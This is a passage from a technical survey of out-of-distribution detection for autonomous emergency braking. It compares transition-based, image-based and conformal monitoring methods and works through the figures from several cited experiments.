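Suppose rain lowers the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5, roughly the difference between the dry and wet decelerations used earlier, while distance and speed stay normal. Inserting this reading gives friction a range of 0.3. The chance that the first cut falls on friction is

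0.3 / (100 + 31.3 + 0.3) = 0.23%,

or about one in 440. In a forest of 100 trees, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that this happens in at least one tree. If each tree holds all 11,134 points, that single tree adds 111 to the average score, which almost reaches the threshold by itself. Cuts on friction are likelier further down the tree, where the groups cover a smaller range, but they displace fewer points there. On a wet road, the score could therefore jump up and down from one reading to the next, depending on the random cuts at each insertion.

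kLabUM's *Caveats and gotchas* recommends rescaling inputs that have different units, for example so that each runs from 0 to 1. With distance and speed on that scale, the chance of a first cut on friction rises to 0.3/2.3, or 13%. But this kind of scaling divides by the range in the training data, which is zero for a constant, so the designer has to choose the scale for friction by hand. A simple check for any change in friction would also work in the simulator. A real car has no sensor that reads friction directly, though, and has to estimate it from how the wheels and the car respond.

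### Normal values, abnormal changes

A monitor has to compare successive readings to detect a slippery road, and it can use a model of how the car's state normally changes, learned from data. Each transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The monitor uses a model M, trained on transitions from in-distribution driving, to predict s′ from s and a. The nonconformity score is the prediction error, which is the difference between M(s, a) and the actual s′.

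For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the controller sends a brake command that slowed it at 8 m/s² in training. The model predicts 19.2 m/s a tenth of a second later. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 5 m/s², the actual speed is 19.5 m/s. Both speeds are ordinary, but the 0.3 m/s error is evidence that something has changed.

This approach could also catch the moving obstacle sooner. Every tenth of a second, a car at 25 m/s gets 2.5 m closer to a stationary obstacle, but 2.7 m closer to one approaching at 2 m/s. A monitor with exact distances would detect this 0.2 m difference immediately. The perception network from the rain experiment had an average error of 0.56 m, which would hide the difference at first, but after a full second the car would be 2 m closer than expected, and the monitor could probably detect that.

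An independent speed reading would help detect even the error caused by the replacement camera lens discussed earlier. If every estimate is two-thirds of the true distance, the gap appears to shrink by only 17 m per second when the car is travelling at 25 m/s. A constant error is harder to find because the changes between estimates are still correct, as they would be if every estimate were 11 m too long.

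More fundamentally, transition detectors can't detect a slippery road until the controller commands harder braking than the road's grip allows, which may not happen until an emergency. On a wet road that allows at most 5 m/s² of deceleration, a car braking at 3.8 m/s², the average in the successful CARLA run, slows almost exactly as it would on a dry road, so the prediction error stays small. Detecting the slippery road earlier would require a brake test or other evidence, such as the outside temperature, wiper use or slight wheel slip.

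The method is also weaker when the training data include lead cars that speed up and slow down. The next distance is then much harder to predict from the car's own speed, so a faulty estimate has to be further off before the method can detect it.

### A transition detector for emergency braking

Gardille and Ahmad (2023) tried this approach on emergency braking in CARLA in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*. Every 0.1 seconds, their controller chooses whether to brake or accelerate, based on the car's speed and a neural network's estimate of the distance to the obstacle. Because CARLA responds to commands with a delay, the state also includes earlier distances, speeds and actions. Without this history, the same state and action could lead to different next states, and the model would predict them poorly.

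They assume that the prediction errors in training conditions follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A change in the car or its surroundings should push the average error away from zero, so they apply Student's t-test to the last T errors:

τ = D̄ / (σ̂ / √T),

where D̄ is the average error and σ̂ its standard deviation. A value of τ beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. Some situations are harder to predict than others, so they train a second network to predict the standard deviation for each state and action, and use its output in place of σ̂. This makes the test more sensitive to small changes.

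Gardille and Ahmad tested the monitor on two changes, each large enough to cause occasional collisions. The first increased the car's acceleration by 10%. The second replaced clear midday weather with heavy rain at sunset, which made the network overestimate the distance. They report an AUC of 0.82 for the first and 0.93 for the second. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a random out-of-distribution case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the rain test, the monitor detected the abnormal distance estimates even though it did not use the images.

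The test needs more than 50 steps to reach significance, which is over five seconds. In that time, a car at 95 km/h travels 132 m, further than the entire braking approach. If a change shifts the average error by b, τ grows to about (b/σ)√T, so detection takes about (2σ/b)² steps. Fifty steps correspond to a shift of 0.28σ, a little over a quarter of the normal spread. Detecting a change within the 0.2 seconds allowed by the tightest case in the previous section would require a shift of 1.4σ. A detector like this can find an altered engine or steady rain during ordinary driving, but it is too slow for a change that begins during the braking approach.

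The t-test also detects only changes in the average error. If a fault makes the distance estimate jump up and down around the right value, the errors grow but their average can stay near zero. The test assumes that successive errors are independent, but in a moving car they often aren't, so it may find changes that are not there. In their two-page student abstract, Gardille and Ahmad describe the false-alarm rate as low but give no figure.

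### What a detection guarantee requires

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents one method for detecting both states that were rare in training and environments that respond differently from the training environment. The method uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the next state into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, with the current state as an additional input. The network reconstructs a next state well if that state often followed the current one in training, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual transition. Five such networks, each with different random starting weights, score every transition.

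The detector does not take the action as an input, because the trained controller always takes the same action in the same state. In a car, this assumption fails when the driver or a fallback takes over the brakes, and the detector could then wrongly flag their braking as a change in the environment.

To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues run the controller in the training environment and collect a calibration set of in-distribution data, which shows what errors are normal. They sort all the errors from smallest to largest and choose a number δ between 0 and 1. The threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm when all five networks have errors at or above the threshold. They say this guarantees that it detects out-of-distribution transitions at a rate of 1 − δ.

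If δ is 0.05, for a guaranteed detection rate of 95%, the threshold is so low that 95% of normal errors exceed it. The errors of all five networks will exceed it on at least 75% of normal transitions, and possibly up to 95%, depending on how often the networks agree. A brake with this monitor would get false alarms almost constantly. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false alarms.

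The guarantee also depends on an assumption about out-of-distribution data, which the calibration set doesn't contain. Normal data is enough to limit false alarms, but limiting missed shifts requires some knowledge of the shifts. For a single network, the guarantee holds only if out-of-distribution errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones. Some shifts make errors smaller. For example, if the grip varied in training and then stays at its average value, the car becomes easier to predict. Even when the assumption holds, requiring all five networks to agree lowers the detection rate that the argument can support from 1 − δ to 1 − 5δ, or 75% in this example. A detector that could not distinguish normal transitions from out-of-distribution ones would meet the same guarantee by raising an alarm on nearly everything.

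The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee, though none involves driving. They cover four standard simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking with a four-legged robot, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Each detector was tested on 2,000 episodes per task. Half were unchanged, a quarter had random disturbances to the actions, and a quarter had altered physics, such as different gravity or mass. The new detector had the best overall AUC on all four tasks, from 0.759 to 0.875. AUC measures how well the scores separate unchanged episodes from altered ones across all thresholds, so these results do not test whether the guarantee holds at any particular δ.

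Prashant and colleagues also found that predicting two steps ahead made detection more accurate but delayed the alarm. That delay could be acceptable in a car, whose speed barely changes in a tenth of a second.

### The controller's own uncertainty

A less demanding approach uses the controller's own uncertainty as the alarm signal. A DDPG actor outputs a single brake value with no indication of confidence, so its uncertainty has to be estimated. Dropout repeats the calculation several times with random units in the network switched off, and DropConnect does the same with random connections. If the outputs vary widely, the network is uncertain. Uncertainty can also be estimated by training several networks on different samples of the data and measuring how much their outputs differ. All three methods use the current state, before the car has acted on it, so in principle they can raise an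 alarm one step earlier than a transition detector.

But they respond only to the current state. If the road becomes slippery while distance and speed stay in their usual ranges, the network receives familiar inputs and its uncertainty does not rise. It can rise only after the altered motion has taken the car into an unfamiliar state, as happened with the forest and the moving obstacle.

Prashant and colleagues' results for altered physics fit this. The table gives the AUC on each task for their detector, PEDM (an earlier transition detector that predicts the next state with several networks), and two detectors based on the controller's uncertainty.

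| Task | Prashant and colleagues | PEDM | Dropout | DropConnect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spacecraft | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.583 | 0.548 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.376 | 0.641 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.614 | 0.625 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.750 |

The transition detectors did better on three of the four tasks. On the robot, dropout did worse than guessing, which means the controller's uncertainty was usually lower when the physics had changed. For unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, dropout did nearly as well as the new detector on the spacecraft (0.850 against 0.852) and better on the pendulum (0.823 against 0.797). Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable signal of unfamiliar states but a poor signal of changed dynamics.

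*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) supports the same ranking. It compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in the spacecraft task, and PEDM had the best average AUC, 0.874, against 0.720 for disagreement between networks. The fault most like a slippery road changed the spacecraft's response only when the controller fired the main engine, much as a wet road matters only when the car brakes hard. PEDM was also the best detector for this fault, but its AUC was only 0.636, and it never raised an alarm in the remaining 334 steps.

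PEDM was generally slow to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Vardhan and Sztipanovits's reduced forest also uses a maximum as its threshold. Disagreement between networks raised alarms after 132 steps on average, and simple statistics over a short window of recent readings did so after only 49. Even a detector with a good AUC is of little use for emergency braking if its threshold is so high that the alarm comes after the crash.

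In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a larger comparison, with fifteen detectors and six tasks. A new transition detector reached an average AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.864 for disagreement between networks. It combines a model that predicts the next state with one that works backward to the previous state. The backward model added nothing, and they recommend leaving it out. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped most, raising the AUC by 0.040 at a medium fault severity. For a brake that takes 20 readings a second, this window covers one second.

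The recommended version also compares each score with normal scores from the same point in the episode, because prediction errors often grow during a normal episode. Braking probably has a similar pattern, since the last few metres of a stop look different from the first. But an emergency can begin at any distance, so a braking monitor should compare scores at similar distances or times to collision rather than at the same step.

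*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses only two statistics, the average of the readings over an episode and a measure of their similarity to a summary of the training data. It reports that this detector matches or beats more elaborate ones with about 600 times less computation. An emergency braking system cannot wait for an episode to end, but it could compute similar statistics over a short window.

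It is still unclear whether a car needs both a transition detector and a check on single readings. When Mittag and colleagues added a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action to their transition detector, the average AUC did not improve (0.957 against 0.958). But all four faults in that comparison (noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden jump in the readings and a stuck actuator) also disturb the transitions. A car that starts its approach at 75 mph instead of 70 obeys the same physics, so a good transition model may predict its motion almost perfectly. The controller in the reduced-forest experiment crashed from that speed, and a monitor that checked only transitions might not have raised an alarm.

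## Monitoring the camera images

A perception network takes whole camera images as input, far more data than the few numbers a braking controller uses. In the rain experiment described earlier, each image had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The monitor has to reduce these to a single nonconformity score within a twentieth of a second, before the next image arrives.

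### Comparing pixels

The simplest score is the distance from the new image to the most similar training images. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) extended their rain experiment and tried this score with the ten nearest of 8,160 training images. Each score took about two seconds to compute, while the camera delivered another 40 images.

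Faster hardware would help, but pixel distance is also a poor measure of danger. If the clouds part and every colour value in the image rises by 5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the squared distance between the images before and after is 5² × 150,528, or 3.8 million. A pedestrian who covers 10 × 25 pixels and differs from the background by 60 levels in each colour adds 60² × 750, or 2.7 million, which is less than the slight change in light.

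A learned model lets the monitor check a new image without searching through the training images. Developers train a network on in-distribution images, and its weights serve as a compact summary of what those images have in common. On the road, the monitor runs each new image through this network.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each latent variable a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder works from a random draw z from these distributions. Training maximizes

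E[log p(x|z)] − D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It penalizes latent distributions q(z|x) that stray from a fixed reference p(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The nonconformity score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction x̂:

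α = ‖x − x̂‖².

An autoencoder trained only on in-distribution images should reconstruct unfamiliar images less accurately. Cai and Koutsoukos trained theirs on the perception network's training images and collected another 2,040 images for the calibration set. The autoencoder had 1,024 latent variables, one for every 147 numbers in the image. In heavy rain, the reconstructions lost details such as the rain on the ground, and the scores rose. The scores of normal and out-of-distribution images still overlapped, because the rain increased gradually.

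### Distance from a centre

An autoencoder learns to copy images, and its use as a monitor is a by-product. Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network specifically to recognize normal data. The network φ maps each image to a point, and training moves the points for normal images as close as possible to a fixed centre c. With n training images and weights W, it minimizes

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²,

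where the last term keeps the weights in each layer l small. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖².

A network could meet this objective perfectly, but uselessly, by mapping every image to c. It could do so with weights of zero and bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, that produce c. Deep SVDD therefore leaves out bias terms and avoids activation functions with an upper limit. Cai and Koutsoukos first trained an ordinary autoencoder, copied its encoder weights into the new network, and set c to the average output for the training images before continuing training.

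In the rain experiment, this score separated normal and rainy images better than reconstruction error did, and it needs no decoder. Its single centre may be a weakness. If the training data include motorways by day and city streets at night, the network has to map both to the same place, and it may learn to ignore differences that would also reveal an unfamiliar scene.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tried both scores on real images from Ford's test cars, using a network that predicts changes in the car's heading. The training images came from one drive in cloudy weather, mostly on a freeway. With suitable alarm settings, the monitors raised no false alarms on 50 similar sequences and missed at most one of 50 sequences from a sunny residential area. This was an easy test because the weather and road type changed together, and it involved no braking.

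Neither score measures harm. In the test with black lines painted across the road, both monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, including the 36 that did not end in a crash.

### Finding the cause

A monitor that can identify rain as the cause of an alarm is more useful than one that can only flag an unusual image. The car could then switch to radar, for instance, and allow for a slippery road. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) look for the cause in the latent variables.

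A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder whose training loss multiplies the KL divergence by a number β. With β = 1, a change in rain or brightness tends to affect many latent variables at once. A value above 1 penalizes storing information more heavily, so a few variables end up holding most of it, and some of these respond mainly to one feature of the scene. If β is too high, the variables hold almost no information, as happened at β = 1.9 with Ramakrishna and colleagues' CARLA images.

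They choose β and the number of latent variables with an automated search that aims for a large mutual information gap. For a latent variable L and a feature f, such as the rain level, the mutual information is

I(L; f) = H(L) − H(L|f),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is large if knowing the rain level makes L much easier to predict. The gap is the difference between the two latent variables with the highest mutual information for that feature, so a large gap means that one variable responds to rain much more than any other.

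On the road, the monitor adds up the divergences of the most informative variables. For a normal distribution, each divergence is

D = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 contributes 0.8. If heavy rain moves its mean to 3, the contribution rises to 4.8. If this is the variable that responds to rain, the monitor can report rain as the likely cause. The calculation uses only the encoder, so the car doesn't need the decoder after training.

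Ramakrishna and colleagues motivate the method with a steering example. They trained a steering network on two CARLA scenes and then raised the precipitation to 60%, beyond anything in the training data. The steering errors grew, and the car hit a side wall. In another run, the steering was accurate until the brightness jumped from 20% to 50% after ten seconds.

Retraining may break the link between a variable and a cause. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) found that a variable could drop out of the most informative group when they trained the same architecture on a different dataset. Developers would therefore have to identify the rain variable again after each retraining, using images with known rain levels.

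### Using the perception network's own features

All the scores so far need a second network. The perception network already computes its own summary of each image in its hidden layers, and a monitor can measure how far these features h are from the centre m of the training features:

d = √Σ(hᵢ − mᵢ)².

Chen and Wang (2025) tested this with the object detector YOLOv5 in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars. They trained the detector on 32,608 CARLA images from seven simulated towns, then added more than 20 levels of two kinds of noise to test images. As the noise increased, the feature distance grew and the detector located objects less accurately.

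Normal images from one reference town had distances of about 180 to 200. Images from other towns had distances of 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs 260 to 280. Chen and Wang used a plot of these distances to choose a threshold of about 240, which is within the range for the other towns. Since the detector was trained on seven towns, a threshold based on one of them may flag images that the detector handles well.

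The threshold may also be too high for noisy images. Chen and Wang measured how much the detected objects overlapped with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match, in noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Removing the flagged images raised the average overlap from 0.0284 to 0.0354. They present this as a 24.6% improvement, but both values are close to zero. The detector had probably failed on most of these images well before the distance reached the threshold.

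Chen and Wang also tried features from general pretrained networks, including ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. They chose the detector's own weights so that the monitor responds to the same features as the detector and the car computes them only once. General features could still be valuable for emergency braking, because the detector learned only ten kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. A network trained on a much wider range of photographs is more likely to have distinctive features for a horse or a fallen tree.

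A vision-language model, trained on images and text, could also compare a camera image with written descriptions such as "heavy rain" or "overturned truck". The Vanderbilt braking experiments used no pretrained models of either kind, and Chen and Wang tested object detection without braking, so these results don't show how well such models would monitor images for an emergency brake.

### Weighting the pixels that matter

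Reconstruction error can rise for harmless reasons. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's normal runs, it rose after about five seconds, when the car passed a speed limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The sign has nothing to do with the distance to the car ahead.

In their 2022 article, Cai and Koutsoukos address this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences the perception network's output. One of their two methods searches for the mask that changes the output most. The other, VisualBackProp, traces activity in the deeper layers back to the pixels. For an image of height H and width W with C colour channels, the weighted reconstruction error is

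α = (1/HWC) Σ s(h,w) × (x(h,w,c) − x̂(h,w,c))²,

where s(h,w) is the weight of the pixel in row h and column w. For deep SVDD, they multiply the image by the map and train a new network on these masked images.

The weighting reduced the effect of the road sign but made little difference to false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos tried six alarm settings on the 108 normal runs. Across all six, the autoencoder raised four false alarms without weighting and three with it, while deep SVDD's total rose from four to five. Weighting increased the autoencoder's average detection delay from 18–20 images to 21–24, which is more than a second, and deep SVDD's by only about one image. The article's text, however, describes all the delays as under 20 images.

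They explain that the weighted scores react later because rain just above level 20 hardly affects the distance estimate. A later alarm is then reasonable, but in the wet motorway example the monitor had only 0.7 seconds, or about 13 images, for detection.

Small objects create the opposite problem, because they can be dangerous but hardly change the score. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view. In a 224-pixel-wide image, a pedestrian 40 m away is about 5 pixels tall and 1 or 2 pixels wide, or roughly 7 pixels. If the autoencoder is normally off by 5 levels per colour value, the total squared error is 3.8 million. If the reconstruction omits the pedestrian and is off by 100 levels there, the total rises by only 210,000, or less than 6%. The totals for normal images could easily differ by more than that. A higher resolution would not change this, because the pedestrian would still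 fill the same share of the image.

Saliency weighting helps if the perception network responds to the pedestrian. If the network does not respond, the saliency map may give the pedestrian's pixels almost no weight, and the weighted score could be less sensitive than the unweighted one. Scoring small patches of the image separately and using the highest score would avoid this dependence, but each extra patch adds another chance of a false alarm.

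### Including the distance estimate

Cai and colleagues build the network's output, the distance c to the obstacle, into the autoencoder. A predictor estimates c, and a small network converts the estimate into a reference distribution p(z|c) for the latent variables. An image of a car at 10 m therefore has a different reference from one at 40 m, whereas an ordinary variational autoencoder uses the same reference for every image. The score is again the reconstruction error, either plain or weighted by each pixel's contribution to the distance estimate.

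Cai and colleagues collected 19,900 CARLA images with rain levels from 0 to 20, spread almost evenly over distances from 0 to 50 m. They used 15,920 for training and 3,980 for calibration. They then tested the monitor on three kinds of shift, with 50 runs for each. For the second kind, they removed all images between 15 and 45 m from the training data and retrained the model. The ranges in the table come from two alarm settings.

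| Shift | Runs missed, plain score | Runs missed, weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain level between 30 and 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Distances missing from the training data | 11–13 of 50 | 2–3 of 50 |
| Lead car twice the normal size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The plain score may miss unseen distances because a car at 30 m looks like something between a car at 14 m and one at 46 m, so the autoencoder can reconstruct it fairly well. Weighting mostly solved this problem but caused false alarms in 3 or 4 of 50 normal runs, while the plain score caused none. False alarms in 6–8% of normal approaches would be far too many if the car braked hard each time.

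The rain test skips levels 20 to 30, where detection is hardest. The distance estimate for the oversized car was much too short at first because the car filled more of the image, so a hard stop would be the wrong response to the alarm. Cai and colleagues did not test an unusually small vehicle, which is the more dangerous case.

The braking tests also don't compare this model with an autoencoder that ignores the distance estimate, so they can't show how much including the estimate helps. Cai and colleagues made this comparison only for handwritten digits. When the test images showed digits missing from the training data, the AUC was 0.878 with the output included and 0.723 without it.

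### Unfamiliar but simple images

An autoencoder can also reconstruct an image well because the image is simple. Feng and colleagues trained one on handwritten Japanese characters and tested it on handwritten digits. The AUC was 0.504, no better than guessing.

For an emergency brake, fog is the more worrying example. It turns much of the image into smooth grey, which is easy to reconstruct, while hiding the car ahead. Feng and colleagues correct for this with image entropy, which here measures how varied the pixels are in each small neighbourhood. If an image has less entropy than the training average, they increase its score by the ratio

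(average entropy of the training images) / (entropy of the new image).

(Their printed formula uses the smaller of this ratio and 1, which would leave simple images unchanged, but their description implies the larger.) On the digits, the correction raised the AUC to 0.939.

The results on driving images were mixed. Feng and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-distribution images and measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The correction raised precision from 0.634 to 0.788 for fog added to real city-traffic images from the nuScenes dataset, and from 0.542 to 0.706 for darkened images from Synthia, a simulated dataset. But precision fell slightly, from 0.540 to 0.531, for foggy Synthia images. Feng and colleagues suspect that average entropy works poorly for very bright images.

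### Motion instead of appearance

Their main proposal is to monitor how things move. Optical flow estimates how far each part of the image has moved between two frames, on the assumption that its brightness stays the same:

I(x + Δx, t + 1) = I(x, t),

where I is the brightness, x a position in the image, t the frame number and Δx the movement. Distant buildings barely move in the image and so largely disappear from the flow, while nearby objects stand out. Flow should therefore depend less on what a particular city looks like.

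The detector computes six flow fields from seven consecutive images. One encoder processes the horizontal movements and another the vertical ones, each with 12 latent variables. The score is the sum of the KL divergences of all 24 latent variables, so this method also needs its decoder only during training.

Feng and colleagues compared the flow detector with their own versions of the Vanderbilt autoencoder and β-VAE. They trained each on 27,519 Synthia images and, separately, on 1,870 nuScenes images. The hazardous-motion test consisted of 60 Synthia sequences with events such as a car or pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane, a crash ahead, or a rapidly closing gap. The Synthia simulator generated some of the rain, and visual-effects software drew the rest over dry images. The table shows precision at a threshold that catches 95% of out-of-distribution images.

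| Test | Autoencoder | β-VAE | Optical flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthia, hazardous motion | 0.397 | 0.413 | 0.483 |
| Synthia, simulated rain | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| Synthia, added rain | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.969 |
| nuScenes, added rain | 0.653 | 0.504 | 0.713 |

The flow detector's AUC on the Synthia tests was between 0.980 and 0.992, while the best results for the autoencoder and the β-VAE were 0.791 and 0.810. For added rain in Synthia, both Vanderbilt methods had AUCs below 0.5, so they tended to give dry images higher anomaly scores than rainy ones. The good results in CARLA may therefore not carry over to more varied driving, since every CARLA run was a similar approach to a stopped car. On the real nuScenes images, however, the autoencoder had a slightly higher AUC than the flow detector (0.871 against 0.834), although the autoencoder's precision at this threshold was lower.

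The flow detector also transferred better between datasets. When Feng and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUC fell by at most 0.064. In equivalent tests of the Vanderbilt methods, six of the eight AUCs were around 0.5 or lower.

Hazardous motion was the hardest test, and more than half of the flow detector's alarms were false. Feng and colleagues lowered the share of false alarms by replacing the standard reference distribution with a much narrower one based on the training data's flow values. They also replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which compares means and spreads directly and keeps training stable when the reference is narrow. These changes raised precision to 0.826. Precision would be much lower on the road, where hazardous motion makes up a far smaller share of the images than in the test.

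A rapidly closing gap counts as out-of-distribution in this test, but AEB has to work in exactly that situation. A flow detector trained on ordinary driving could raise an alarm in every emergency, including those the brake handles well. To avoid this, the detector's training data would have to include the same emergency approaches as the brake's.

### Random cuts on images

Vardhan and Sztipanovits apply their reduced random cut forest to images and use no neural networks in the monitor. They trained a braking controller on rain-free camera images in CARLA and collected 8,197 such images for the forest. The procedure started with 100 random images, whose average score was about 5.62, and ended with 1,050, or 12.8% of the total. The resulting alarm threshold was 23.26.

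They then assembled a test sequence that began with 125 dry images, followed by five images with heavy rain, five with medium rain and five with light rain, with 30 dry images between the groups. All the rainy images scored above the threshold and all the dry ones below it. In another sequence, the forest also detected single images of each rain level. This could be an advantage when the monitor has only 0.2 seconds, or four images, to raise an alarm.

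The experiment gives little evidence about false alarms, because the first sequence contains only about nine seconds of dry images at 20 images a second. Vardhan and Sztipanovits don't say whether these images were separate from the ones they used to build the forest. If they weren't, low scores would be expected. The rain also appears suddenly, so the test doesn't show how the forest responds to a gradual increase. Rain is the only change they tested, and they leave real images, a comparison with autoencoders and real-time operation to future work.

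They also don't explain how they turned an image into a point for the forest. If they used the raw pixels of a 224 × 224 image, a rough calculation shows why rain would be easy to detect and a pedestrian would not. If each of the 150,528 colour values varies over 100 levels in training, their combined range is about 15 million. Rain that pushes a tenth of the values 20 levels beyond their usual range adds 300,000. The first cut then has about a 2% chance of isolating the image, which would displace all 1,050 stored images. This adds about 21 to the expected score, which alone is close to the threshold. The distant pedestrian from the earlier example affects only 21 colour values. Even if each goes 50 levels beyond its usual range, the first cut adds less than 0.1.

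### Failures on familiar images

Some perception failures involve images that are not unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognizes traffic signs in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in so few training images that the network never learns it. An image score might flag either sign if the sign is large enough in the image. But the network may also fail to learn a sign that the training data do cover, because of how the developers tuned the network. A score based on unfamiliarity is unlikely to flag an image of that sign, because the image is familiar.

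The table compares the scores for use with an emergency brake. Some entries under "Likely to miss" are inferred from how the score works and have not been observed in a braking test.

| Score | Needs | Cost per image | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error | In-distribution images | Encoder and decoder | Fog and other simple images; small objects |
| Deep SVDD | In-distribution images | One network, no decoder | Small objects; differences the network learned to ignore |
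| β-VAE | In-distribution images, with labels such as rain level to identify causes | Encoder only | Changes that the selected variables don't capture |
| Hidden-layer distance | Access to the perception network | Very little, since the features already exist | Objects that the network's features don't represent |
| Saliency weighting | Another score and access to the perception network | A saliency map in addition to the other score | Objects that the perception network overlooks |
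| Autoencoder with distance estimate | Images with known distances | Encoder and decoder | Some unseen distances, unless weighted |
| Optical flow | Video that includes emergency approaches | Flow calculation and two encoders | Unfamiliar objects that move normally; anything hidden in dense fog |
| Reduced forest | In-distribution images and a way to represent them as points | Insertion into 100 trees | Small objects, if it uses raw pixels |

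## Turning scores into an alarm

A monitor that scores 20 camera images a second scores 72,000 an hour. If it raises an alarm whenever a single score crosses a threshold, and 1% of normal images cross it, it will raise 720 false alarms an hour. Many would come in bursts because consecutive images look alike, but even a few bursts an hour would be far too many for a car that brakes hard each time. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses weaker shifts. Most monitors therefore collect evidence from several images before they raise an alarm, which slows detection.

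### From score to p-value

A nonconformity score has no natural scale. A squared error of 3.8 million may be normal for one autoencoder and extreme for another. Inductive conformal anomaly detection, the method that Cai and Koutsoukos use, converts the score into a p-value by comparing it with scores from normal data:

1. Split the in-distribution data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
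2. Train the scoring model on the proper training set only.
3. Score every calibration example and store the scores.
4. On the road, score each new input and compute its p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high.
5. Flag the input if the p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 0.01.

In the rain experiment, the calibration set had 2,040 images. If 51 of them score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is 51/2,040, or 0.025. The car has to store only the calibration scores, not the images.

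The method guarantees that the chance of flagging a normal input is no higher than the chosen limit, provided that the input and the calibration examples are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order, as with cards from a well-shuffled deck. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Under this condition, a new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 2,041 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 20 is 20/2,041, just under 1%. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so even random numbers would satisfy the guarantee, although they couldn't distinguish unusual inputs from normal ones.

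Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is too weak for an emergency brake. The strictest possible rule flags only images stranger than all 2,040 calibration images, and it would still flag one in 2,041 normal images, or 35 an hour.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that a manufacturer might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Because a manufacturer has only one set, its actual false-alarm rate can differ from that average. With 2,040 independent calibration images and a 1% limit, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so an unlucky manufacturer could end up with 1.4% in every car it sells. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but these make the detector somewhat less sensitive.

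### Betting on small p-values

The p-values of normal inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a shift should produce many small ones. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, describe a test for this that works like gambling. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p-value being small. The power martingale multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1) for each p-value p, so after n of them it is

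M = ∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressively the player bets. The average of εp^(ε−1) over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so the player neither gains nor loses on average as long as the inputs are normal. A process with this property is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C, so a capital of 100 is strong evidence that something has changed.

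At ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so the capital grows when the p-value is below 0.25 and shrinks when it is above. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and three in a row multiply it by 125. With a p-value of 0.5, the factor is 0.71, and three in a row reduce the capital to about 0.35 times its starting value.

A p-value of zero makes the factor infinite. The plain formula gives zero whenever an image is stranger than every calibration image, which happens to normal images too, and no later evidence could bring the capital back down. The usual correction is to count the new input as one of the examples:

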